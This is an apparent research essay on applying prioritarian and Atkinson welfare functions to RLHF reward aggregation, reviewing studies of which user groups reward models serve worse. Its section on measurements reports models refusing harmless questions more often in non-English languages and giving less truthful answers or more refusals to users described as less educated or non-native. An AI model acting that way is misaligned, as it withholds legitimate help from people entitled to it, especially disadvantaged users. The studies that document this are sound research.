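A rule that sets weights by rank violates separability, the principle that a choice should not depend on how well off unaffected people are. Suppose the lowest of three people gets a weight of 3, the middle one 2 and the highest 1. Able and Baker could have 50 and 100, or 54 and 90. If a third person, Rick, has 70 either way, the second option wins by 392 to 390. If Rick has 10 either way, the first wins by 230 to 228. Rick's level would decide the choice even if he lived on another planet or had died centuries ago. The philosopher Larry Temkin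 thinks the levels of unaffected people can matter. He imagines space travellers who could send a mineral-rich asteroid to a poor planet, and argues that they should sacrifice more to do so if its people are worse off than everyone else in the universe than if they are equally poor but better off than others.

Leximin, a version of max-min that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, violates continuity. It also gives absolute priority to the worse off. If Darsh is slightly worse off than thousands of people with the same serious illness, a leximin planner would use a pill to stop his headaches getting slightly worse, even if the same pill could cure all the others. Sufficientists limit this absolute priority to people below a threshold and give no extra weight to anyone above it.

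These arguments do not determine ε. The prioritarian formula allows many different rankings, and Parfit writes that we must use our judgement to decide how much larger a benefit to the better off has to be to outweigh one to the worse off.

### Levelling down

Suppose half of a population is blind. Blinding everyone else would remove the inequality but help nobody. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must still accept that this would be better in one way. Parfit calls this the levelling down objection. Moderate egalitarians reply that the losses would always outweigh the gain in equality. Temkin accepts the implication but still opposes blinding anyone. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) says the objection has considerable force but is not decisive.

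Prioritarians avoid the levelling-down objection because they see nothing good in a loss that benefits no one. In the three-policy example, policy P gave rewards of 0.90 to group A and 0.50 to group B. Cutting group A's reward to 0.50 would lower the Atkinson score at every finite ε and leave the max-min score unchanged. A developer who trained the policy only to minimise the gap between the groups, or the Atkinson index of inequality, would count this cut as a success. Many philosophers find the objection powerful, but some respondents to health surveys choose to level down.

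### Harsanyi's theorem, premise by premise

The economist John Harsanyi published an influential argument for adding up benefits without extra weights in 1955. Alignment researchers now cite it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use it to justify the population's average utility as a training target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* give the premises of a simple version:

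- Measurable well-being: numbers represent people's levels of well-being and the differences between levels, and both are comparable from one person to another.
- Bernoulli: a gamble is exactly as good for a person as its expected well-being for that person.
- Ex ante Pareto: if two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall.
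- Anonymity: swapping people's levels leaves an outcome equally good.
- Expected utility: each outcome has a moral value, and planners should rank gambles by their expected moral value.

A two-person case shows how the premises combine. Suppose Carlie is at 80 and Dave at 20. Anonymity implies that this is as good as Carlie at 20 and Dave at 80. The expected-utility premise then implies that tossing a coin between these outcomes is as good as having either for certain. Each person expects 50 from the toss, so by the Bernoulli premise it is as good for each of them as a certain 50, and by ex ante Pareto it is as good overall. So 80 and 20 is as good as 50 and 50. With more people, a lottery over all the ways of assigning the levels gives the same result. Every distribution is as good as an equal split of its total, and a larger equal split is better for everyone, so only the total matters.

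A prioritarian thinks 50 and 50 is better, so must reject at least one premise. One option is to reject Bernoulli. Perhaps a coin toss between 80 and 20 is worse for Carlie than a certain 50, because a possible loss of 30 matters more than an equally likely gain of 30. If the value of a gamble to a person increases with the expectation of some concave function of well-being, the other premises lead to a prioritarian ranking with that function as g. Inequality aversion between people would then equal the appropriate aversion to risks to one person's well-being. Prioritarians who keep Bernoulli must reject either ex ante Pareto or expected utility.

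Applying the theorem to reward models takes further argument, whatever one thinks of prioritarianism. Bradley-Terry rewards come from raters' choices between finished outputs, which are not usually choices between gambles, so the data don't support the Bernoulli premise. The premise that well-being is measurable also fails if the groups' reward scales are not comparable. Aouad and colleagues assume a common scale by having every user assign zero to the same reference option and giving everyone's choices the same amount of random noise.

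Harsanyi's argument doesn't justify ordinary RLHF, because pooled choices can't reliably reveal the average, as Shirali and colleagues prove. The error can be large. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 from an output, compared with the reference option, while 30% lose 10. The average is −2.3, but in Aouad and colleagues' model users would choose the output about 51% of the time, so a reward model fitted to their pooled choices scores it above the reference.

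### A lottery for two people

Prioritarians who accept Bernoulli's hypothesis can handle uncertainty in two main ways. In the ex ante version, a planner calculates each person's expected benefit and then transforms it. In the ex post version, the planner transforms the benefits in each possible outcome and then takes the expectation.

The table compares a coin toss with a certain outcome, using the square root as the transformation (ε = 0.5). Each pair gives Carlie's level, then Dave's.

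| | Heads | Tails | Each person expects | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 80, 20 | 20, 80 | 50 | 14.14 | 13.42 |
| Certain outcome | 46, 46 | 46, 46 | 46 | 13.56 | 13.56 |

The ex post planner chooses the certain outcome. If Carlie and Dave both want the higher expected benefit, this choice violates ex ante Pareto by overruling their unanimous preference.

The ex ante planner respects their preference and tosses the coin. However it lands, one person ends up with 80 and the other with 20, which the planner's own square-root formula ranks below 46 each. The planner therefore knows in advance that the toss will turn out worse than the alternative. Tossing the coin could not be an expected-utility choice under any moral values for the outcomes that match the formula's ranking.

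Utilitarians face no such conflict, and many regard that as a strong argument for their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the conflict arises for every ranking that satisfies Pigou-Dalton, so anyone who cares about distribution at all has to accept it. Parfit defends the ex post version with a similar case. One of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is very badly off and the other very well off, but we don't know which. We could raise the badly-off man from 10 to 20, or the well-off man from 80 to 91. The second act gives each man a higher expected level, 50.5 rather than 50. Parfit still favours the first, because we know it would be better for whichever of them is badly off.

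The order of the calculations determines which version a developer applies. Averaging each group's rewards over many prompts and sampled outputs before applying an Atkinson function follows the ex ante version, while applying a concave function to the reward of every output before averaging follows the ex post version. A third method is to calculate the equally distributed equivalent of each possible outcome and average the results, which gives 45 for the coin toss and 46 for the certain outcome. This method also violates ex ante Pareto, though not when everyone is sure to share the same fate. Its particular disadvantage is that the ranking may depend on people whom the choice cannot affect.

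### One person's risks and two people's claims

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue that the Priority View treats risks to one person too much like conflicts between people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of their example, Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment, and doctors must treat her before they know which. Treating for the severe impairment would leave her well-being at 4 if she develops it and 7 if she develops the slight one. Treating for the slight impairment would leave it at 2 or 10, respectively. The second treatment gives her higher expected well-being, 6 against 5.5. But if well-being is transformed by a square root, the first treatment has the higher ex post score, 2.323 against 2.288.

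Suppose that Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. Treatment could raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. An ex post prioritarian would help Bernard, based on the same calculation used to choose the severe treatment for Anandi. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the cases differ morally because Anandi's possible loss comes with a possible gain to her, whereas Bernard gets nothing from Chimwala's gain.

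Some prioritarians reply that the transformation applies only to conflicts between people, so Anandi should get the treatment with the higher expected benefit. Ex ante prioritarians reach the same conclusion about her without restricting their view. Others accept the ex post verdict. Parfit argues that doctors deciding for an unconscious patient whose wishes they don't know should be more cautious than the patient might rationally be, and that a conscious patient's own choice should normally prevail.

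Parfit also describes two imaginary hells. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer for one minute, and the total suffering is slightly greater. Neither hell contains inequality, so egalitarians cannot use inequality to explain why the first seems worse, but prioritarians can say that each person in the first is far worse off.

The objection is strongest when a developer transforms the reward of every output. Even with a single user, the policy would learn to prefer safe, mediocre answers to riskier ones with a higher average reward. The user might reasonably want the riskier answers, since a bad one would harm nobody else. Averaging each person's rewards before transforming them avoids this problem, but it requires data that link outputs to people.

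### Worse off in what?

Parfit leaves open whether priority should go to people who are worse off over their whole lives, worse off at the time, or in more urgent need. He imagines a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. Everyone involved would prefer the holiday to that much relief. Giving priority to people with worse lives favours the holidays, while giving priority to urgent needs may favour the treatment. Parfit says the urgent-needs view is not absurd but sets it aside. Some prioritarians give weight to both a person's whole life and their current condition.

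An AI system can also give priority to individual bad conversations or to users whose conversations are worse on average. Suppose one user has nine conversations with a reward of 0.9 and one with a reward of 0.2, while another has ten with a reward of 0.6 each. At ε = 1, weighting by conversation makes a small gain in the first user's bad conversation count three times as much as the same gain in one of the second user's. Weighting by average reward instead makes the second user's gains count about 1.4 times as much as the first user's, because the first user's average is 0.83.

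The priority can reverse again if we judge who is worse off by life as a whole instead of by the assistant's quality. Suppose a rich user can expect 74 healthy years but gets bad answers, with an average reward of 0.50, while a poor user can expect 62 healthy years and gets good answers, with an average reward of 0.80. The developer can raise only one user's reward, by the same small amount in either case. If ε = 5.36 is applied to rewards, as most machine-learning work would do, the rich user's gain counts about 12 times as much as the poor user's. Health economists would apply the same ε to lifetime health, which makes the poor user's gain count 2.6 times as much as the rich user's.

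The philosophical case for priority mostly supports the second calculation. Adler and Holtug define priority over lifetime well-being, and a disappointing assistant does little to make a rich person's life go badly. The first calculation needs a different defence, such as the view Parfit calls deontic egalitarianism. Deontic egalitarians believe that whoever distributes a good should distribute it equally unless there is a reason not to, though they don't think inequality is bad in itself. A developer distributes good answers, not healthy years, so on this view a rich user whose dialect the assistant misunderstands has a complaint against the developer, however well the rest of that user's life is going. Because this complaint is about fair treatment, a developer who relies on it should not present the resulting weights as help for the disadvantaged.

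### Preferences and benefits

A reward model predicts people's choices, and people sometimes choose what does them no good. For example, a worried patient may prefer an answer that wrongly dismisses a symptom. If patients in the worse-off group tend to choose such answers, giving their rewards more weight would increase the harm to them by training the assistant to give them more false reassurance.

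Parfit writes that benefits might include health, length of life or education, and need not consist of happiness or fulfilled desires. Health economists use such a measure when they count healthy years. For a developer, the nearest equivalents are outcomes such as whether the user got a correct diagnosis or filed a valid claim. A developer who uses these measures can be accused of deciding what is good for people. Parfit's point about the conscious patient suggests that the developer could partly answer this by respecting informed choices that mainly affect the person making them. Respecting choices doesn't help when raters choose on behalf of other users, or can't tell that a response is false.

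Distinguishing prioritarian from utilitarian aggregation also requires a separate measure of benefit. John Broome has questioned whether the two really differ, since anyone can define a new measure of well-being equal to g(w) and add it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a measure of well-being must be plausible without being adjusted to fit a moral ranking. Bradley-Terry rewards lack this independent plausibility as a measure of well-being. A developer who takes their logarithm might therefore be giving priority to the worse off or, as with a direct weight, only correcting the scale.

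### Should inequality aversion vary with the stakes?

The Atkinson function uses the same ε in every situation, so multiplying everyone's level by the same number never changes how it ranks distributions. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, reject this property. They start from medical triage, where hospitals often treat the sickest first in normal times but switch to saving the most lives in an emergency. They propose social welfare functions that become more utilitarian as society's overall welfare falls and closer to max-min as it rises.

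Simply switching between utilitarian and max-min rules at a welfare threshold can lead to a contradiction. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 10% and 50%, and the only ventilator would double either one's chance. A utilitarian gives it to the stronger patient, for an average of 55%. A max-min planner gives it to the weaker one, for a minimum of 20%. Now suppose the utilitarian rule applies when welfare is below 40% and max-min applies otherwise. Following the utilitarian rule results in welfare of 55%, where max-min should have applied, while following max-min results in welfare of 20%, where the utilitarian rule should have applied.

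Echenique and colleagues solve this by requiring the welfare level that sets the rule to equal the level that the rule produces. In their simplest illustration, welfare v lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum,

which gives v = average / (1 + average − minimum). For the ventilator, v is 0.38 if the stronger patient gets it and 0.30 if the weaker one does, so the stronger patient has priority.

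Applying the same formula to the three policies from the earlier example shows how much the overall level can matter:

| Rewards | P | Q | R | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.621 | 0.698 | 0.700 | R |
| One tenth of the original | 0.0795 | 0.0797 | 0.0700 | Q |
| One hundredth of the original | 0.00817 | 0.00809 | 0.00700 | P |

The direction of the change is open to dispute. Echenique and colleagues also characterise the opposite rule, which gives more priority to the worst off as welfare falls, and cite governments that responded to crises by moving education funds towards vulnerable students. Both rules violate separability, because the weights depend on overall welfare, which depends partly on the welfare of people whom the decision cannot affect.

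In both versions, inequality aversion depends on how well off society is overall, not on how much is at stake in a single decision. The triage argument therefore does not support setting a higher ε for questions about chest pain than for requests for poems, because both could come from the same society on the same day. If wrong answers about chest pain do more harm, the measure of benefit should already reflect that, and raising ε as well would need a separate moral argument.

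## Measurements of which users current systems serve worse

A developer who wants to prioritize worse-served groups has to find out which groups those are and why the system serves them worse. The cause matters because a faulty reward model and a real conflict between groups need different remedies.

### How well reward models predict each group's choices

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine publicly available reward models on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and more than 1,500 people around the world. Participants had scored several answers to each of their prompts. For every pair of answers, Li and colleagues checked whether the reward model and the participant preferred the same one. A group's agreement rate is the share of its members' pairs on which the model and the participant agreed. The gap for an attribute such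 as religion is the highest group agreement rate minus the lowest.

| Attribute | Range of gaps across the nine models (percentage points) | Models with statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |
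| Employment status | 1.3 to 5.3 | 8 |

A large gap between groups can be the result of noise. Religion divides the participants into about ten groups, some of them small, so the highest and lowest of these noisy averages will differ a lot even if a reward model predicts everyone equally well. One model's religion gap of 10.1 points was not statistically significant. The ethnicity gaps were smaller but significant in all nine models.

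In a second test, on opinions, Li and colleagues prompted language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers with reward models. Answers in the voice of non-religious people had an average reward of −6.33, against −7.08 for Muslims and −7.23 for Buddhists. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.9 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 71% that people will choose the higher-scoring answer. But these answers are imitations, so a low score might reflect stereotyped writing rather than views that real Buddhists hold.

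Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the agreement gap by fine-tuning two small reward models to give equal scores to imitated answers from different groups, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Without the penalty, the best solution would be a reward model that gives every answer the same score, which would treat all groups equally but be useless. Averaged over the nine attributes they studied, the gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. General quality also fell, with the second model's score on difficult chat comparisons dropping from 84.9 to 73.9.

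### Fixing a measurement or adding a weight

An equity weight does not make a reward model more accurate. Suppose output X is better than output Y by 0.05 for each user in group A (80% of users) and by 0.10 for each user in group B (20%). The reward model measures group A's benefit correctly but gets group B's backwards, scoring Y 0.10 higher. The plain average still ranks X first, because 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 outweighs 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. If the developer counts group B's rewards three times to help that group, Y wins by 0.06 to 0.04, and both groups are worse off.

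A weight is the right remedy when the measurements are accurate and helping one group makes another worse off. The developer needs more data from a group if the reward model was trained on too few of that group's choices, and needs to retrain or correct the model if it makes systematic errors on the group's prompts or answers. A weight can fix a measurement error only when the reward model uniformly understates a group's gains.

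A reward model can agree with one group's preferences less than another's because it has too little data or because it gives each answer a single score, and the gap alone doesn't show which is the cause. Li and colleagues suspect that companies recruit raters unevenly across regions, which would call for more data. But a model with a single score per answer can't match the preferences of two groups that want opposite things, however much data it has.

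### The cost of safety training in different languages

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make answers to harmless questions less useful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this side effect in four open-weight models by comparing each with a copy whose weights had been edited to remove an internal "refusal direction". The prompts were harmless questions that sound sensitive, 100 from each of three benchmarks, in English and in translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful, and the safety cost is how often it preferred the answer from the copy without the refusal behaviour.

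For Google's Gemma-3, the penalty was 17.5% in English and averaged 36.8% in the other five languages, a gap of 19.3 percentage points. The gap was 10.9 points for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 for Llama-3.3. For Qwen3 it was −10.3, meaning the penalty was higher in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute that reversal to safety behaviour that activates less often outside English.

In every language, the judge preferred the edited copy of Gemma-3 less than 50% of the time, so it favoured the safety-trained version overall. Korean speakers would therefore not be better served by switching to the edited copy, which also does worse on general tests. However, safety training makes answers worse in more cases for Korean speakers than for English speakers.

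Refusals explain much of the gap on the hardest benchmark. There, the safety-trained Gemma-3 refused more often than its copy, by 22 percentage points in English and 53 in Vietnamese. On an easier benchmark, safety training added slightly fewer refusals in Korean than in English, yet the loss from safety training was 38% in Korean and 21% in English. When both versions answered, the losing answer was most often less practical or less complete.

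Some of the gap reflects differences in answer length. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, Gemma-3's gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points. On prompts that don't sound sensitive, Gemma-3's gap was 6.2 points and Qwen2.5's vanished. The automated judge agreed fairly well with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, though the comparison used only one speaker per language.

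The remedy for these gaps is better safety data, because a model can detect a prompt's language. It could learn to answer harmless Korean questions more fully without giving English speakers worse answers, so there is no trade-off between the two groups that would require an equity weight. If the reward model favours needless refusals in Korean, giving extra weight to Korean speakers' rewards would produce more of these refusals.

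The choice of training data affects which users bear the cost. Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples were English safety data or ordinary instructions. The safety data produced a cost of 57.9% in English and an average of 41.6% in four other languages.

### One reward model for conflicting tastes

Users who share a language can still want incompatible answers. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one preferred detailed answers, and one preferred technical, formal answers. The raters made 971 comparisons, and each followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time.

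Gopinadh and colleagues sorted raters into three groups by the answers they preferred. A single reward model fitted to all the comparisons predicted 56.2% of one group's choices but only 41.2% and 40.3% of the other two groups' choices, below the 50% expected from guessing. Fitting a separate reward model to each group raised accuracy to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%, and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

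The paper presents this as a majority dominating two minorities, but all three groups had the same number of raters, so group size cannot explain the gap. The test set included only a quarter of the raters, or about 15 people, so a difference of 9.6 points could easily be chance.

The experiment illustrates why weighting groups within a single reward model is a poor substitute for training separate models. Counting the concise group's comparisons twice would push the single model towards short answers and make it worse at predicting the preferences of the group that likes detail. Separate models improved predictions for all three groups. A developer who still had to train one shared policy could then apply an equity weight to these more accurate rewards. Gopinadh and colleagues did not do this.

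### Dialect, fluency and background

Research on African American English shows more directly that a reward model can be less accurate for one group of users. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into the dialect. On average, the 17 reward models they tested picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often after the prompts and answers were translated, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal higher, but when the same question was in dialect, it scored an answer that gave a PIN higher.

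Extra weight on dialect speakers' rewards would give that mistake more influence. It would also be hard to know which way to correct the scores. All 17 models gave lower scores to the machine-translated dialect than to the mainstream originals. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured the dialect and two showed no significant difference. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found similar instability. Reward models scored words found only in the dialect higher than words found only in standard English, but often penalised the dialect in full reasoning problems.

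Yang also found that the eight language models tested, including GPT-5.5, reasoned less well on problems written in the dialect. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces before a model processes it. To test this, Yang had nine smaller models read text one character at a time, and the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. This suggests that the gap comes from what the models learned in training, and that the remedy is to change the training.

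Mire and colleagues also found that reward models favour replies in mainstream English even when the user writes in dialect. This may not harm users, since native speakers of several English dialects in *DialectLLM* (2026) greatly preferred replies without the informal or exaggerated features they might use themselves. A developer who counted every standard-English reply as a loss to dialect speakers would give weight to a harm that many of them do not feel.

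The effect of limited fluency is easier to interpret but modest. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated Chinese users' writing requests into English at controlled levels of fluency and collected answers from 34 open-weight models to 5,000 versions. A one-step improvement in a single aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling, on a four-point scale was associated with answers 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. For a tenfold increase in model size, the gain was about 0.21 points. A language model wrote the English versions, so they may differ from what real learners write. Spelling and punctuation, and how fully the prompt developed its ideas, mattered most. A vague prompt may leave out facts that the model needs, and then a clarifying question would help more than an equity weight.

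Models often serve users in some countries worse because they lack knowledge about those countries. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of earlier work, reports high accuracy on questions about everyday culture in the United States and much lower accuracy on questions about Ethiopian culture asked in Amharic. Weighting Ethiopian users' rewards more heavily cannot supply facts that the model never learned.

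Other researchers tell a model about the user and look for changes in its answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) added short user biographies to multiple-choice questions for GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3. All three models gave less truthful answers when the biography described someone with little education or weak English. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. These models are now old, and most of the biographies were invented and, by the researchers' own account, exaggerated. Still, to close this gap, the developer has to stop the model from withholding answers because of the biography. That requires neither new knowledge nor a trade-off between groups, because the same model answered the same questions for other users.

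*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gave four models invented profiles of Indian and American students and asked for explanations of maths and science problems. Income affected the explanations in every model. The gap between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 school grades on readability formulas, which are based largely on word and sentence length. Gupta and colleagues treat simpler text as a disadvantage, but it may help some students learn. A developer who rewarded text complexity and gave poorer students extra weight would train the model to write them longer words, whether or not this helped them learn, so the remedy has to start with a measure of what students learn.

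### Worse served and worse off

None of these studies shows that the users with the lowest measured rewards are also the people whose lives go worst. If they are not, the case for giving them extra weight rests on their claim to fair treatment by the developer rather than on priority for the disadvantaged (see the discussion of moral arguments).

The evidence from real users is suggestive but mixed. In PRISM, reward models' agreement differed significantly by employment status in eight of nine cases, but by education in only two. Employment status is a loose guide to hardship, since it separates retired people from workers whether or not they are poor. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) gave three models real users' earlier conversations and then asked them high-stakes questions, for example about salaries and benefits. The answers differed most by region, religion and ethnicity,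 and least by education and political leaning. These differences could reflect worse advice for some users or sensible responses to their circumstances.

Studies that vary income or education directly, like those of Poole-Dayan and Gupta, use invented people. They can show that a model reacts to these details, but not how many disadvantaged users reveal them or how much the reaction harms those users. PRISM's participants are real, but Li and colleagues warn that it may over-represent people who speak English and have internet access. None of these comparisons include people who gain nothing from AI because they never use it.

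To justify an indirect weight based on life outcomes, a developer would need to measure how much an assistant helps particular people and match those measurements to the same people's income, health or expected healthy years. Group averages can't replace this individual matching. For instance, a direct weight for all non-English speakers would include many well-off people and exclude English speakers who are poor.

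### Models as allocators

Language models may also decide how to divide benefits among others. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models assign maths and general-knowledge tasks to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Efficiency was the number of tasks completed successfully per unit of computing cost. Equality was one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all recipients get the same number of tasks and close to 1 when one gets them all. The overall score was the product of the two.

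| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule favouring the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Rule favouring recipients with the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |

Shi and colleagues' table suggests that the models gave up equality without getting most of the available output in return. No model reached an efficiency above 70, while a simple rule reached 122, and random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models. One reason is that several models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on how they actually performed. These results cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that most models are utilitarian by default, which it bases on their acceptance of severe inequality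 for the sake of output.

The benchmark also defines a recipient's welfare as the number of tasks it receives. Every task then adds the same amount to total welfare, so a utilitarian would be indifferent about who gets it. The recipients are programs with no stake in the result, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would treat people.

The models' choices also varied with the instructions. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning cut its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. Across ten models, promising rewards for equal distributions or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. A developer who wants a model to allocate according to a particular ε would therefore have to specify it.

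## Experiments that train or select outputs with a welfare function

A developer who has a reward model for each person or group can use a social welfare function to pick the highest-scoring of several outputs from a language model, or to train the model to produce high-scoring outputs. Researchers have tried both since 2022. Some experiments changed the reward models and the aggregation rule at the same time, so an improvement for the worse-off group could have come from either change.

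### Selecting statements that a group can accept

The early experiment closest to the health economists' method comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write statements that people with different political opinions could endorse. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and divided them into 746 small groups. Each participant wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model generated possible consensus statements from the group's opinions, and participants rated their agreement with each one on a seven-point scale.

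A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with a statement, given that person's written opinion. At the selection stage, the language model wrote 16 statements and the reward model scored each one for every participant. An Atkinson function combined the participants' scores, and the system chose the statement with the highest result. The system could therefore apply a different ε to the same 16 statements without retraining. To use the function, Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that scores were cardinal and comparable between participants.

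With ε = 0, the selected statements received more agreement than statements from the same language model without the selection step, both on average and from the least satisfied member of each group. Participants preferred their favourite of the system's statements to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time.

In a further experiment, the researchers compared ε = 0, ε = 1 and max-min. If the choice of function mattered, the statements chosen by each rule should have done best by that rule's own standard, but none did. Statements chosen for their average score even had higher minimum agreement than those chosen by max-min, which was the only difference distinguishable from chance. Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting for the average had already raised agreement among dissenters, leaving little for the other rules to improve. This is plausible because compromises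 were often available. When participants started on different sides of a question, the system found a statement that everybody at least somewhat agreed with in 41% of cases.

Another possible explanation is that rewards learned from comparisons contain arbitrary constants. These constants cannot change which statement has the highest average reward, but they can change who appears least satisfied, so the max-min rule may sometimes have prioritized the wrong person.

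The choice of whose opinions to include had a clearer effect than ε. Sometimes the researchers gave the model only some of a group's opinions without telling the participants. People whose opinions the researchers left out rated their agreement about half a point lower than the others.

This experiment used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that is far behind current systems. Later researchers mostly moved from selecting outputs to training policies, and from small discussion groups to large groups of users with different tastes.

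### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start with a theorem about a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices. They compare the policy it produces with the policy that would be best for one particular group, and prove a minimum size for that group's loss. The minimum is proportional to

η₁·D(u,1) + η₂·D(u,2) + …,

where u is the group in question, η₁ is group 1's share of the feedback, and D(u,1) measures how differently groups u and 1 choose between outputs. Suppose one group supplies 90% of the feedback, another supplies 10%, and the distance between them is 0.5. The sum is 0.45 for the smaller group and 0.05 for the larger one.

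Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward training, but they measure each group's loss against a policy tailored to that group. If two groups want incompatible things, no shared policy, including a max-min policy, can match both tailored policies. The theorem explains why pooled feedback tends to serve small groups badly, but it does not show that max-min is the right remedy.

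The method first sorts users into groups with a procedure called expectation-maximisation. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with a rough reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that makes that user's recorded choices most probable, refits each model to its assigned users, and repeats both steps. In tests with two simulated groups, it had placed every user correctly after four rounds. However, the groups are based only on users' preferences, so the group with the lowest reward could consist of rich people with unusual preferences.

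At each small training step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, and adjusts the policy to raise it. Which group is lowest depends partly on the arbitrary constants in the separately fitted reward models.

A developer might choose max-min without special concern for the worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which means planning for the least favourable mix of users. The average reward across a mix of groups cannot be lower than the reward of the worst-served group, so the least favourable mix consists entirely of that group. This equivalence is a reason to use max-min when the developer does not know who will use the system, but a much weaker one once the developer knows each group's share of users.

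In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so neither group had to give up much.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated users from three pairs of groups with contrasting tastes, then judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's. Each cell in the table below gives this win rate for the first group, then the second. The ratios are the numbers of users from the two groups in the pooled training data.

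| Pair of groups | One reward model, 1:1 | One reward model, 10:1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% | 57.5%, 60.0% |
| 2 | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% |
| 3 | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

The paper reports an improvement of over 33% for minority groups, which matches the relative gain for the first pair, from 45.1% to 60.0%. Across the three pairs, the minority gains an average of about 12 percentage points over the 10:1 policy. The majority loses nothing in these comparisons and loses at most about one point at the other ratios that Chakraborty and colleagues tested.

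The comparison with the 10:1 policy probably overstates the benefit of max-min. Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting the separate reward models to equal numbers of users from each group, and they give only one max-min result per pair. Compared with a single reward model trained on equal numbers, max-min raises the second group's win rate by only about 4 points on average. The test used just 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The second group gained in all three pairs, which makes it more credible that max-min helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

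These results also show no trade-off between average welfare and the welfare of the worst-off group. When groups are weighted by their share of users, the max-min policy has a higher average win rate than all twelve single-reward policies (three pairs at four ratios each), so a utilitarian would choose it too. Much of the gain may therefore come from fitting a separate reward model to each group, which corrects a measurement error, rather than from giving priority to the worst off. The comparison does not include a policy trained on the plain average of the same two reward models, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

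### When the worst-off group is small

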